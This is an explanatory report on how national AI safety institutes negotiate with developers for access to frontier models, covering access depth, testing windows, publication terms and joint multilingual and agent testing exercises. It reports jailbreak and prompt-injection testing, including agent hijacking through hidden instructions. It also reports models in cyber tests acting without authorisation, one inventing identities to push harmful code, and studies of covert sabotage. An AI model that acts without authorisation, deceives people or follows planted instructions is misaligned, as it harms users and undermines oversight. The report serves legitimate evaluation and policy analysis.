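# Joint and separate bargaining by national AI safety institutes for access to developers' models

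## The institutes, their network and the access they seek

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United Kingdom opened its institute in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada and others followed. The institutes assess what a new model can do, such as how far it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and report to their governments, if possible before the public can use the model. They generally have no right to see a model early, so they have to ask the developer, which decides whether to give them access.

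In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and let only organisations it chose use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it almost immediately, while only Germany's cybersecurity agency, of eight national agencies in Europe, confirmed that it had opened talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access by September, after months of wrangling over its type and scope, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

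Several governments sought much the same access from the same company, with very different results. Negotiating as one party might have won them better terms. The terms are everything a developer and an institute settle about access: how long the institute has the model, which version it gets, how closely it may examine the model's internals, what it must keep confidential and what it may publish. But joint negotiation might also have held the best-placed institute to the pace of the slowest, or made all of them depend on a single negotiator whom a company or a government could pressure.

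### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, bringing together institutes and equivalent offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" and the Network as a "forum", and lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

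The statement's wording on testing is loose. Members "plan to work towards" common best practices, and this work "may include" joint testing exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". An institute could test a model and share none of its findings without breaking any commitment in the statement. The statement does not cover how members get access to models or on what terms.

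After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the words "safety" and "institutes", and the Network's work since then has dealt only with evaluation methods. The ten members stayed, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement, which falls well short of a mandate to speak for the other members. In February 2026 the members published points of consensus. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports their agreement that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that a report should let others repeat the test, and that results should come with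 estimates of uncertainty. In July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the members finished a first guidance document for outside evaluators, covering topics such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs.

All this makes the institutes' results easier to compare, but it doesn't give any institute access to a model. The Seoul material comes closest to that problem in a French contribution on what evaluators should do when time, computing power, expertise and access are short. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice, which is to work out first which decision the test will inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The advice is sensible, but it takes limited access as given.

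The members also do not all want the same things from the Network. NIST, the American standards institute and parent body of the US center, says the center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026)). Many of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, so the Network would be an awkward forum for bargaining with them while one member openly represents their home country.

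The Network's founding statement gives it no authority over developers or its own members, so it cannot require anyone to provide access to a model. Members keep whatever powers their national law gives them.

### What a tester can see

An institute can have one kind of access without the others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about the model, and time.

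In the shallowest form of access, usually called black-box access, the tester uses the model much as a customer would, sending requests and reading the answers, usually through an interface that lets a program send thousands of requests. This brings out dangerous abilities that show up readily and wordings that get round the safeguards ("jailbreaks"), but it is poor at detecting rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A tester who can also read the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each next fragment of text, can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access, along with permission to train the model further on the tester's own data.

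Safeguards are a separate obstacle. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that block certain questions and answers. When a guarded model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal works on that wording, but very little about whether the model could answer without its safeguards. Institutes therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, or for the developer to turn off the filters during the test. The results are then closer to the upper limit of what the model could do for someone who had beaten the safeguards. An institute that also wants to know how hard the safeguards are to beat needs the guarded version too.

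The terms for these kinds of access are not yet settled. Charnock and colleagues class access to the unguarded "helpful-only" model as black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to source code and training data. Two parties could sign an agreement for black-box access and mean different things by it, so an institute that wants the helpful-only model should ask for it by name.

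Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. When a model fails a dangerous task, traces help testers judge whether it was unable to do the task, declined it, or did worse than it could have, which the final answer does not show. A trace may also contain dangerous reasoning that is absent from the answer. Charnock and colleagues include the raw trace in black-box access, though a tester can be given the answers without it.

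Internal documents give testers information they cannot get by prompting the model, including what went into the training data, how the company will deploy the model, what its own tests found and how its safeguards work. Disclosure ranges from a simple assurance, as when OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, to complete reports and transcripts of the developer's attempts to make the model misbehave. The difference matters most when an institute wants to check a developer's safety claims. If a company reports only results obtained with safeguards switched on, its model looks less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypassed them. An institute with the full reports could see this.

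The last kind of access is to the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A tester with full white-box access can watch the model's internal signals as it works, trace how changes inside it alter its output, and retrain it to see what hidden abilities emerge. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed. Developers have the most reason to fear giving this access, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. But an institute can test the model without holding a copy, either through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers or by sending staff to the company's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, in practice, access to model internals and internal documents remains highly limited, and developers decide how much outsiders get.

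The time allowed for testing affects all of these. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. The British institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and must rely on the tools they already have. A drawback of longer windows is that the model may change before release, so the institute may have tested a version the public never gets.

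Every form of deeper access takes up the developer's staff time and adds a place from which secrets could leak. Each additional institute brings at least some of the same work and risk again, so a company has a commercial reason to prefer few testers, apart from any wish to avoid scrutiny.

### Money and legal standing

The members' budgets are very unequal. The US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $86 million at 1.3 dollars to the pound, which is consistent with that ratio. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* lists £240 million for the institute, which must cover several years if £66 million is the yearly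 figure. In October 2026 the finance ministry announced a further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but it did not say what period the money covers, so the annual amount is unclear.

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. The American center has had no permanent director since the last one resigned earlier in 2026, and it has stopped publishing its research. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

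Their mandates differ as well. The British institute is a research organisation inside a government department. In 2025 the commerce secretary told the American center to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found remits ranging from testing models in-house to convening others to agree on good practice. Not all ten members are therefore seeking models to test, and one that mostly convenes others may have little use for model weights even if a developer offered them.

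Despite its funding, the British institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that changing this would take legislation. The government raised the prospect of such a law in 2024. Until one passes, the institute depends on voluntary agreements, which companies have not always kept. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta agreed in 2023 to let it test their models before release, then released new ones without doing so. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, a request that lapsed after 17 days. Asked in October whether the restored access would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence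 of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Among the network's members, the EU is the clearest exception to this reliance on voluntary agreements, since its AI Office enforces binding law on general-purpose models.

An institute's budget is a poor guide to whether it can get access to a model. The American center has an eighth of the money and a mandate built on voluntary standards, but the companies it tests are mostly American and answer to its government in many other ways.

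### Testing, sharing and bargaining

Three kinds of cooperation go by the name of "working together" on model testing, and each asks something different of an institute.

In joint testing, institutes run the same tests on a model and compare their methods, which they can do without involving the developer. When the British and American institutes announced a partnership in April 2024, they promised at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, for which nobody had to negotiate early access. A joint exercise can show that two teams reach different scores because they set the model up differently, but it can't show whether they could have obtained a better model by asking for it together.

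Sharing results means that one institute tests under its own arrangement and passes its findings to the others. The developer's confidentiality terms, which the first institute accepted, may limit what it can pass on. Some secrecy also protects the public, since a report on exactly how a model helped with a chemical weapon could help someone make one. The Canadian institute, in its contribution to the Seoul material, argues for openness about method combined with "selective disclosure" of such details. Sharing can spare a second institute the need for its own access, but it also makes that institute dependent on what the first one chose to test.

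Bargaining together is more demanding, because the institutes would have to accept or refuse terms as a group, and refusing is the harder of the two. If the British institute and the EU's agency had bargained jointly over Mythos in April 2026, the British institute would have had to be ready to tell Anthropic that it would not test the model until the EU's agency could too. That would have risked its early access to a model with serious implications for British security. The Network's mission statement does not require any member to do this.

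Separate negotiations can still affect one another. Harrington and Vermeulen cite reports from 2024 that developers hesitated to give the British institute models before release because this could set a precedent in other countries. A company that reasons this way expects other governments to ask for whatever it grants the first, and it will take that into account in the terms it offers, even when it is negotiating with only one institute.

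## What developers grant in separate agreements

Developers agree on access with one government at a time. The American agreements are the easiest to follow because NIST announces them, though its announcements only summarise them.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the American center, then the US AI Safety Institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gives the center access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement doesn't define "major". If the memoranda don't either, a company could decide for itself that an update was too small to share. It would face no legal penalty for withholding a bigger one, because memoranda of this kind are not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and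 Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, NIST said that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identifies these as the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement does not include the new clauses. The new administration was able to revise, with both companies' agreement, terms that its predecessor had settled less than two years before.

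The same announcement added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet available to the public. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this doesn't establish whether the agreements entitle the center to such versions or whether developers decide each time.

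The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can compare a model's answers about weapons, for example, with secret knowledge of what works. Few private evaluators could do this. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that the center convenes.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release, as Scientific American reported. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance,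 according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

The details are in a framework that the White House finished in August but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The companies at the August meeting agreed to it. Everyone else had to guess which models the framework covers, what thresholds apply, and which "trusted partners" get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). A foreign institute that wanted to ask for the same terms could not have learned them from any public document.

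### Britain and the other members

The British institute has voluntary arrangements with several companies. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after. The American count of more than 40 evaluations came six months later and may include several evaluations of one model, so the two figures don't show which institute gets more access.

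OpenAI writes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes. The AI Security Institute has also expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits without explaining whom it has priority over.

Microsoft signed agreements with the British and American institutes in May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* presents both as pre-deployment testing deals, but its account of the British one describes research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational systems behave with users in sensitive contexts. A research agreement can lead to early access without promising it, so an institute's access depends on what its agreements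 cover, not just how many it has signed.

The European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Bloomberg reported three months later, in September, that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access. Months can pass between agreeing on access and getting it, and the institute cannot test the model in the meantime.

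In other countries, agreements with developers can have little to do with testing. A news item linked from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes the company's memorandum with Singapore's government as meant to advance "safe, responsible AI adoption". That agreement is about using Anthropic's products, and the description includes no promise of unreleased models. Microsoft plans to share testing priorities and methods with institutes in other countries through the Network, which would bring in Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. An institute in one of those countries could currently learn testing methods from Microsoft without having early access to a model.

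### The access window

Developers mostly decide when outside assessors get access to their models and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, writes that companies may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. The company judges which results are meaningful, and it knows the launch date when it schedules the assessment.

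The clearest recent case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as a publicly available version of its Mythos models with strong safeguards. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a public bounty programme produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing. The company added that the British institute had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window", but didn't say how many days the window lasted.

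Three days later Anthropic described the same preparations differently. It said that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private firms and its own teams had tested the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". Both accounts can be true, because that total covers all the testers and the institute may have had only a few days of those weeks. But the later statement alone gives a much more reassuring picture of how long the government testers had.

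Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, so it would be wrong to conclude that the institute was one more week from breaking the model. But the model was unavailable to customers for most of those three weeks, so the public had little chance to look for a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI gave the same institute much more time in 2025. Testing of its safeguards against biological misuse began in May and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and the August launch of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI deliberately did not tie the work to a single launch, and says continuing collaborations like this can be more valuable than one-off tests before release.

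The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same year, but this does not necessarily mean that Anthropic was less generous than OpenAI, because the institute was testing different things. OpenAI's safeguards carry over from one product to the next, so the institute can test them for months while the models behind them change. A finished model can be tested before release only in the short time after training ends, and every extra day of testing delays the launch. An institute could therefore have a long relationship with a company and still get each new model for only a few days.

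The American period of up to 30 days includes at most about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 considered adequate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. But 30 days is a maximum, so unless the unpublished framework adds a minimum, a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still meet the order's terms.

### The version supplied

A company may supply a model at several stages. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints, which are copies saved during development, and the final launch candidates. It names the American and British institutes among the outside testers it has worked with. Early checkpoints give testers time to build and debug their tests, and final candidates let them check whether the results still hold for the model the public will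 get.

OpenAI gave the British institute broader access for the 2025 work on biological safeguards. It provided prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" variants of its models, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous conversations, so they could see why a monitor had missed an attack. Some protections could be switched off one at a time, so the testers could examine a single layer without interference from the others. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers would not keep losing theirs.

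The testers sent in more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response. But the testers' deep access also makes their findings harder to interpret. An ordinary attacker couldn't read the monitor's reasoning and would probably lose the account after a few attempts, so some of the failures would be much harder to find in practice. OpenAI reports the institute's view that, towards the end of the testing, a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. Saying only that the institute "broke" the safeguards would have made them seem much weaker.

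Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the American center learn how the system was built and then find two security flaws in the released product. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining them with hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, the center's team could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, with a success rate of about 50 per cent. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

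Anthropic also granted deep access at that time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites the company's September 2025 account that it gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations the public never saw, internal security information and data from its filters. Granting this access did not oblige the company to do the same for the next model, and a year later it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before release.

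### Who publishes, and who reads the results first

The British government says little about what its institute has tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models tested or the access received, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The institute aims to publish results "where possible". Members of Parliament therefore can't find out from the minister whether a company has stopped cooperating.

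Much of the public record comes from the companies. When the two institutes' work on safeguards became public in September 2025, the AI Security Institute and NIST both referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts for details. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

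This matters most when a finding is ambiguous. The public first learned of the British institute's progress against Fable 5 from half a sentence in Anthropic's launch post. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that researchers from the American center had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have said so, but it was already hard for anyone to check the praise against the center's own reasoning. The center then stopped publishing its reports, which made checking harder, and in August Congress started asking why, according to the Associated Press.

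There is good reason to let the developer see results first, since a report may explain how to take over someone's computer and the company needs time to fix the flaw. In November 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* set out confidentiality and publication terms for third-party testers. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the terms, assessors can publish after a review. How much a review limits testers depends on what the company can remove. Testers keep their conclusions if the company may cut only secrets and dangerous details, but they have little more freedom than contractors if it may object to the conclusions themselves.

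Even so, institutes do publish findings that are probably unwelcome to developers. In the summer of 2026, as Ticong recounts, the British institute reported that models in its own cyber tests had acted without authorisation 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions. In one case an agent offered harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected it. The institute's agreement with Anthropic did not stop it from publishing these findings, which also embarrassed the institute because it had deliberately given the models internet access.

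### Passing results to another institute

The American center planned from the start to work with its British counterpart. In 2024 it promised OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their models "in close collaboration" with the British institute, and the two institutes tested models together that autumn. NIST says that the center also worked with the British institute on its 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In each case, both institutes already had their own relationship with the developer, so neither gained access through sharing to a model that the developer had refused it.

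It is harder to tell what would happen if the British institute wanted to share its results with Canada's. The AI Security Institute lists "sharing findings with allies" as part of its mission, but its website doesn't specify whether companies must consent. OpenAI's account of its work with the two institutes doesn't mention a third. NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions "information-sharing" and evaluators from across the American government, but doesn't name a foreign partner. Testing in classified environments probably makes sharing even harder, because secrecy rules would apply in addition to any restrictions the company requested.

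Secrecy about the terms makes it harder for other institutes to bargain. OpenAI knows what it granted London and Washington, but an institute in Seoul or Ottawa knows only what the others choose to tell it, if their agreements allow them to tell it anything. So it can't easily answer a refusal by pointing out that the company accepted the same request elsewhere. Developers worried about setting a precedent, as Harrington and Vermeulen reported in the British case, can simply keep the terms secret. Secrecy may also help the institute that gets good terms, since a company might refuse them if it expected nine more governments to ask for the same. Standard terms would give up that advantage but guarantee the other institutes a minimum.

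### What a developer gains and what it risks

Government tests give developers expert work they would struggle to buy. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told ITPro that tests for national security risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. The British institute gave OpenAI a dozen or so vulnerability reports before attackers could find the same flaws.

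An agreement with an institute also brings a developer political advantages. OpenAI wants one national set of safety rules in the United States in place of separate state laws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger American center. A company that already works with the center can present this as an extension of existing work. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to the Associated Press. This needn't be cynical, since a well-funded tester would help the public too. But an institute should know that developers can cite its testing in debates about regulation whether or not the tests are thorough.

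Giving outside testers access risks delay, leaks, demands on staff time and harm outside the laboratory. In its August 2026 account of incidents in outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI described the British tests, in which the institute had turned on internet access and the company's cyber filters were off, and a case at Irregular, a private testing firm, where a configuration error let models reach the public internet. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after its models misbehaved. The access that makes a test realistic also makes an accident more serious, so developers have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to limit it.

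Anthropic's experience in June 2026 gives little support to the hope that government testing protects a developer from government intervention. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet on 12 June it imposed export controls that led the company to switch off both new models for all customers. The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers of a way around the safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the same day Anthropic promised its American partners expanded early access to models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant" allocation of computing power.

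Anthropic says the promises combine its earlier work with new proposals, so the export controls may not have caused all of them. Still, they show that a government can get better terms when it matters enough to a company. The list does not mention the British institute, which had tested the same model and made progress against it.

### Other testers

Developers let outsiders test their models before any government institute existed. METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, lists a partnership on GPT-4 and Claude from March 2023, eight months before the British institute opened. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since given it access and free use of their models. It also tests some released models, including DeepSeek's, without their developers' involvement.

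In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work on its internal systems. Depending on the task, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and study models during training, mainly to help its staff, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

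These agreements weaken an institute's position by improving what economists call the developer's disagreement payoff, meaning what it gets if the two sides reach no deal. Suppose the British institute asks OpenAI for four weeks and the right to publish without a review, and OpenAI refuses. Because it has other testers, the company can still launch and point to outside experts who had extensive access, instead of relying only on its own word that the model was safe. OpenAI also says that the private agreements support its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pact that Trump and six technology companies signed in September.

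Private evaluators don't replace everything an institute offers. The four assessments concern whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring works, while the institutes are strongest on weapons and cyberattacks, where secret knowledge matters. Private evaluators also can't offer a government's goodwill. An institute's bargaining position is therefore weakest where its tests resemble METR's or Apollo's. A small institute without links to the intelligence services, in a country where the developer sells little, may have almost nothing to offer that the developer can't get from a private evaluator.

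But an institute can also cite these agreements when it asks for access. OpenAI has now said publicly that outsiders may see its source code and training data, so it can no longer easily tell a government that such access is impossible to arrange. It could answer that it chose these four evaluators and could end their access, whereas a state that has seen its secrets is harder to manage, which would be a more candid reason for refusing than most institutes have heard so far.

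## What the institutes have tested together

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises since late 2024, almost entirely on models that anyone can download. At the end of 2024 the American and British institutes also tested two unreleased models side by side, which is the closest any members have come to joint access.

### The pilot

In October and November 2024, shortly before the Network's first meeting, teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model whose developer, Meta, has published the weights for others to download and run. The institutes didn't have to ask Meta for access, so the exercise can't show how they would have fared in bargaining for it.

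The teams ran three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One contains school maths problems, one tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer, and one covers fourteen languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members thought the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. They went ahead to learn how to run a test together.

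On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent and the Americans at 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long answers could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, and the British score was 94.8.

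The three teams got different scores on the reading test, and no bug explained the gaps. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and scored the model at 82.7 on F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3. The Singaporean team used basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the team that put in less effort would have thought the model safer than it was.

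Only the American team ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests more balanced.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which applied that conclusion. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented the results in Paris in February 2025. The members tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Both are open-weight, so again no developer had to grant access.

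*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into nine other languages, including French, Korean, Telugu and Kiswahili, producing more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used a third AI model to grade the answers. Each participating institute then had people check the grades in one to three languages. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

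Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would warn the user that a request was harmful and then give part of the instructions anyway. Human reviewers also found errors in the automated grading, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

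Vij and colleagues kept the scores anonymous, so readers can't tell which of the two models did worse. The institutes needed nobody's permission to test the models and could have named them. Publishing unflattering results is one of the few ways an institute without legal powers can put pressure on a developer. Still, the institutes had reason for restraint, since they were studying methods and relied on a single run for each language.

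Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, using Mistral Large. Its team ran Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each. It also ran 13,000 prompts, ten times each, from a benchmark that the French government had developed for itself and shared with Britain's institute. The members agreed on prompts and used the same software from the start, which avoided much of the debugging that the pilot had needed.

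### AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks in steps using software tools. The members published the results in July 2025, around a meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 tools and nine languages. The tools were simulated, so a failed test could do no real damage. In one type of task, the file an agent reads for its user contains a planted instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passes if it does the original job and ignores the instruction.

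UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed only about 40 per cent of the tasks in English. The larger model's highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent and the smaller model's was about 35 per cent, whereas pass rates in the multilingual exercise had reached about 99 per cent. The institutes warn that the models and topics differed between the exercises, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Automated grading was also less dependable, with the two grading models disagreeing with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases.

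Britain led the cybersecurity strand again. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, which is a greater concern for anyone relying on such scores. Five members then split the reading of the transcripts.

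In this exercise the members also used closed-weight models, which developers keep on their own servers and let others use remotely. One of the two agents in the fraud and leakage tests was closed-weight, as was one of the two grading models. The institutes didn't name these models, and they mention no agreement with either developer in their summary. They probably used products already on sale, which a paying customer can use without a special arrangement, since *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own statements about the languages each model supports.

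The American institute's role shrank from one exercise to the next. It led the pilot with Britain and Singapore. It does not appear among the participants that Vij and colleagues list for the multilingual tests, nor in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Network's Paris report does list the United States among the members that gave input and analysis on the cybersecurity strand. The list for both strands of the agent exercise includes nine members, all except the United States.

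Days after the Network's first meeting, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the American institute's future under Trump would hamper cooperation. The participant lists don't establish why the United States dropped out, but a group that can't count on its American member for a shared exercise on methods has little reason to expect its support in a negotiation with American companies.

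### Guidance in place of a fourth exercise

The AI Security Institute's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul reports the completion of a guidance document, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, but mentions no new joint test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limited the document to existing tests whose answers can be graded by software, often another model.

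Some of the advice relates to problems in the pilot. Evaluators should always score answers the same way when comparing models, but they may vary the instructions between models if they want to find each one's best performance. They should also record every change so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

The document doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards, tests that need human experts, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something. It also leaves agents to other publications, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. These limits matter for access because an evaluator can run an automated benchmark through the interface that any customer uses, but the members haven't yet agreed on guidance for the tests that need deeper access.

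### Two unreleased models

In June 2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American institute, according to Anthropic's model card (its published description of the model), as quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The American institute did not announce its own memorandum with Anthropic until August. The post also argues that the British testers probably had only the shallowest kind of access. Still, the American institute learned something about an unreleased model through the British institute's arrangement.

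That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They presented each test as a joint evaluation, but there is no sign of a joint contract. The American memoranda were with the American institute alone. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describes later work with both institutes, refers to the company's "respective agreements" with them.

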